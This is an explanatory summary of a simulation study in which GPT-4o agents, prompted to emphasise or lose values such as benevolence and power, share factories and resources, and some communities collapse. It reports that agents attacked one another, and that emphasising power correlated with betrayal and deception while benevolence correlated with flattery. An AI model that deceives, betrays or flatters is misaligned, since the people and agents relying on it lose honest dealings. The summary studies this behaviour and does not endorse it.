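*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how many agents received the same instruction in a simulated community of 25, all running on GPT-4o. Each day, each agent chooses one of three factories to work in, and the workers at each factory share its output equally. Agents can also send messages, give resources away or attack each other. An agent that can't cover its daily consumption is removed, and a community that does well can grow.

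The prompts emphasised or removed one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition. These values describe broader motives than an SVO angle does, and benevolence is the closest to SVO. Removing benevolence from every agent made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power kept the population low. Removing tradition caused a brief boom before the population settled.

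The researchers then varied the share of agents with an altered value in steps of 25 percentage points. The outcome changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents had benevolence removed, or when about three quarters had power emphasised. A group's average concern may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour near these tipping points, which the experiment locates only roughly because its steps were large.

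Zhang and colleagues measured how close a community was to collapse by estimating the gap between the population at which it tends to stay stable and the lower level below which it tends to die out. The gap was 19.0 agents when the agents' values were unchanged, 5.4 without benevolence, 11.2 without power and 21.4 without tradition. Emphasising power also harmed the community.

Concern for others involved a trade-off here as well. Emphasising benevolence raised the scores for mutual support and equality but lowered average output per agent from 1.3 to 1.2. It was also correlated with more flattery between agents (0.79), while emphasising power was correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for each). GPT-5 identified these behaviours in the logs, so the counts may reflect judgements that the two OpenAI models share.

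The results come from a world with deliberately scarce resources, where agents need each other to survive, so benevolence may matter less where resources are plentiful. Tests with a Mistral model gave similar patterns, but the exact thresholds depended on the model. The orientations came from prompts, so they are as temporary as those in the Centipede Game. The researchers don't claim that their findings apply to models whose values come from training.
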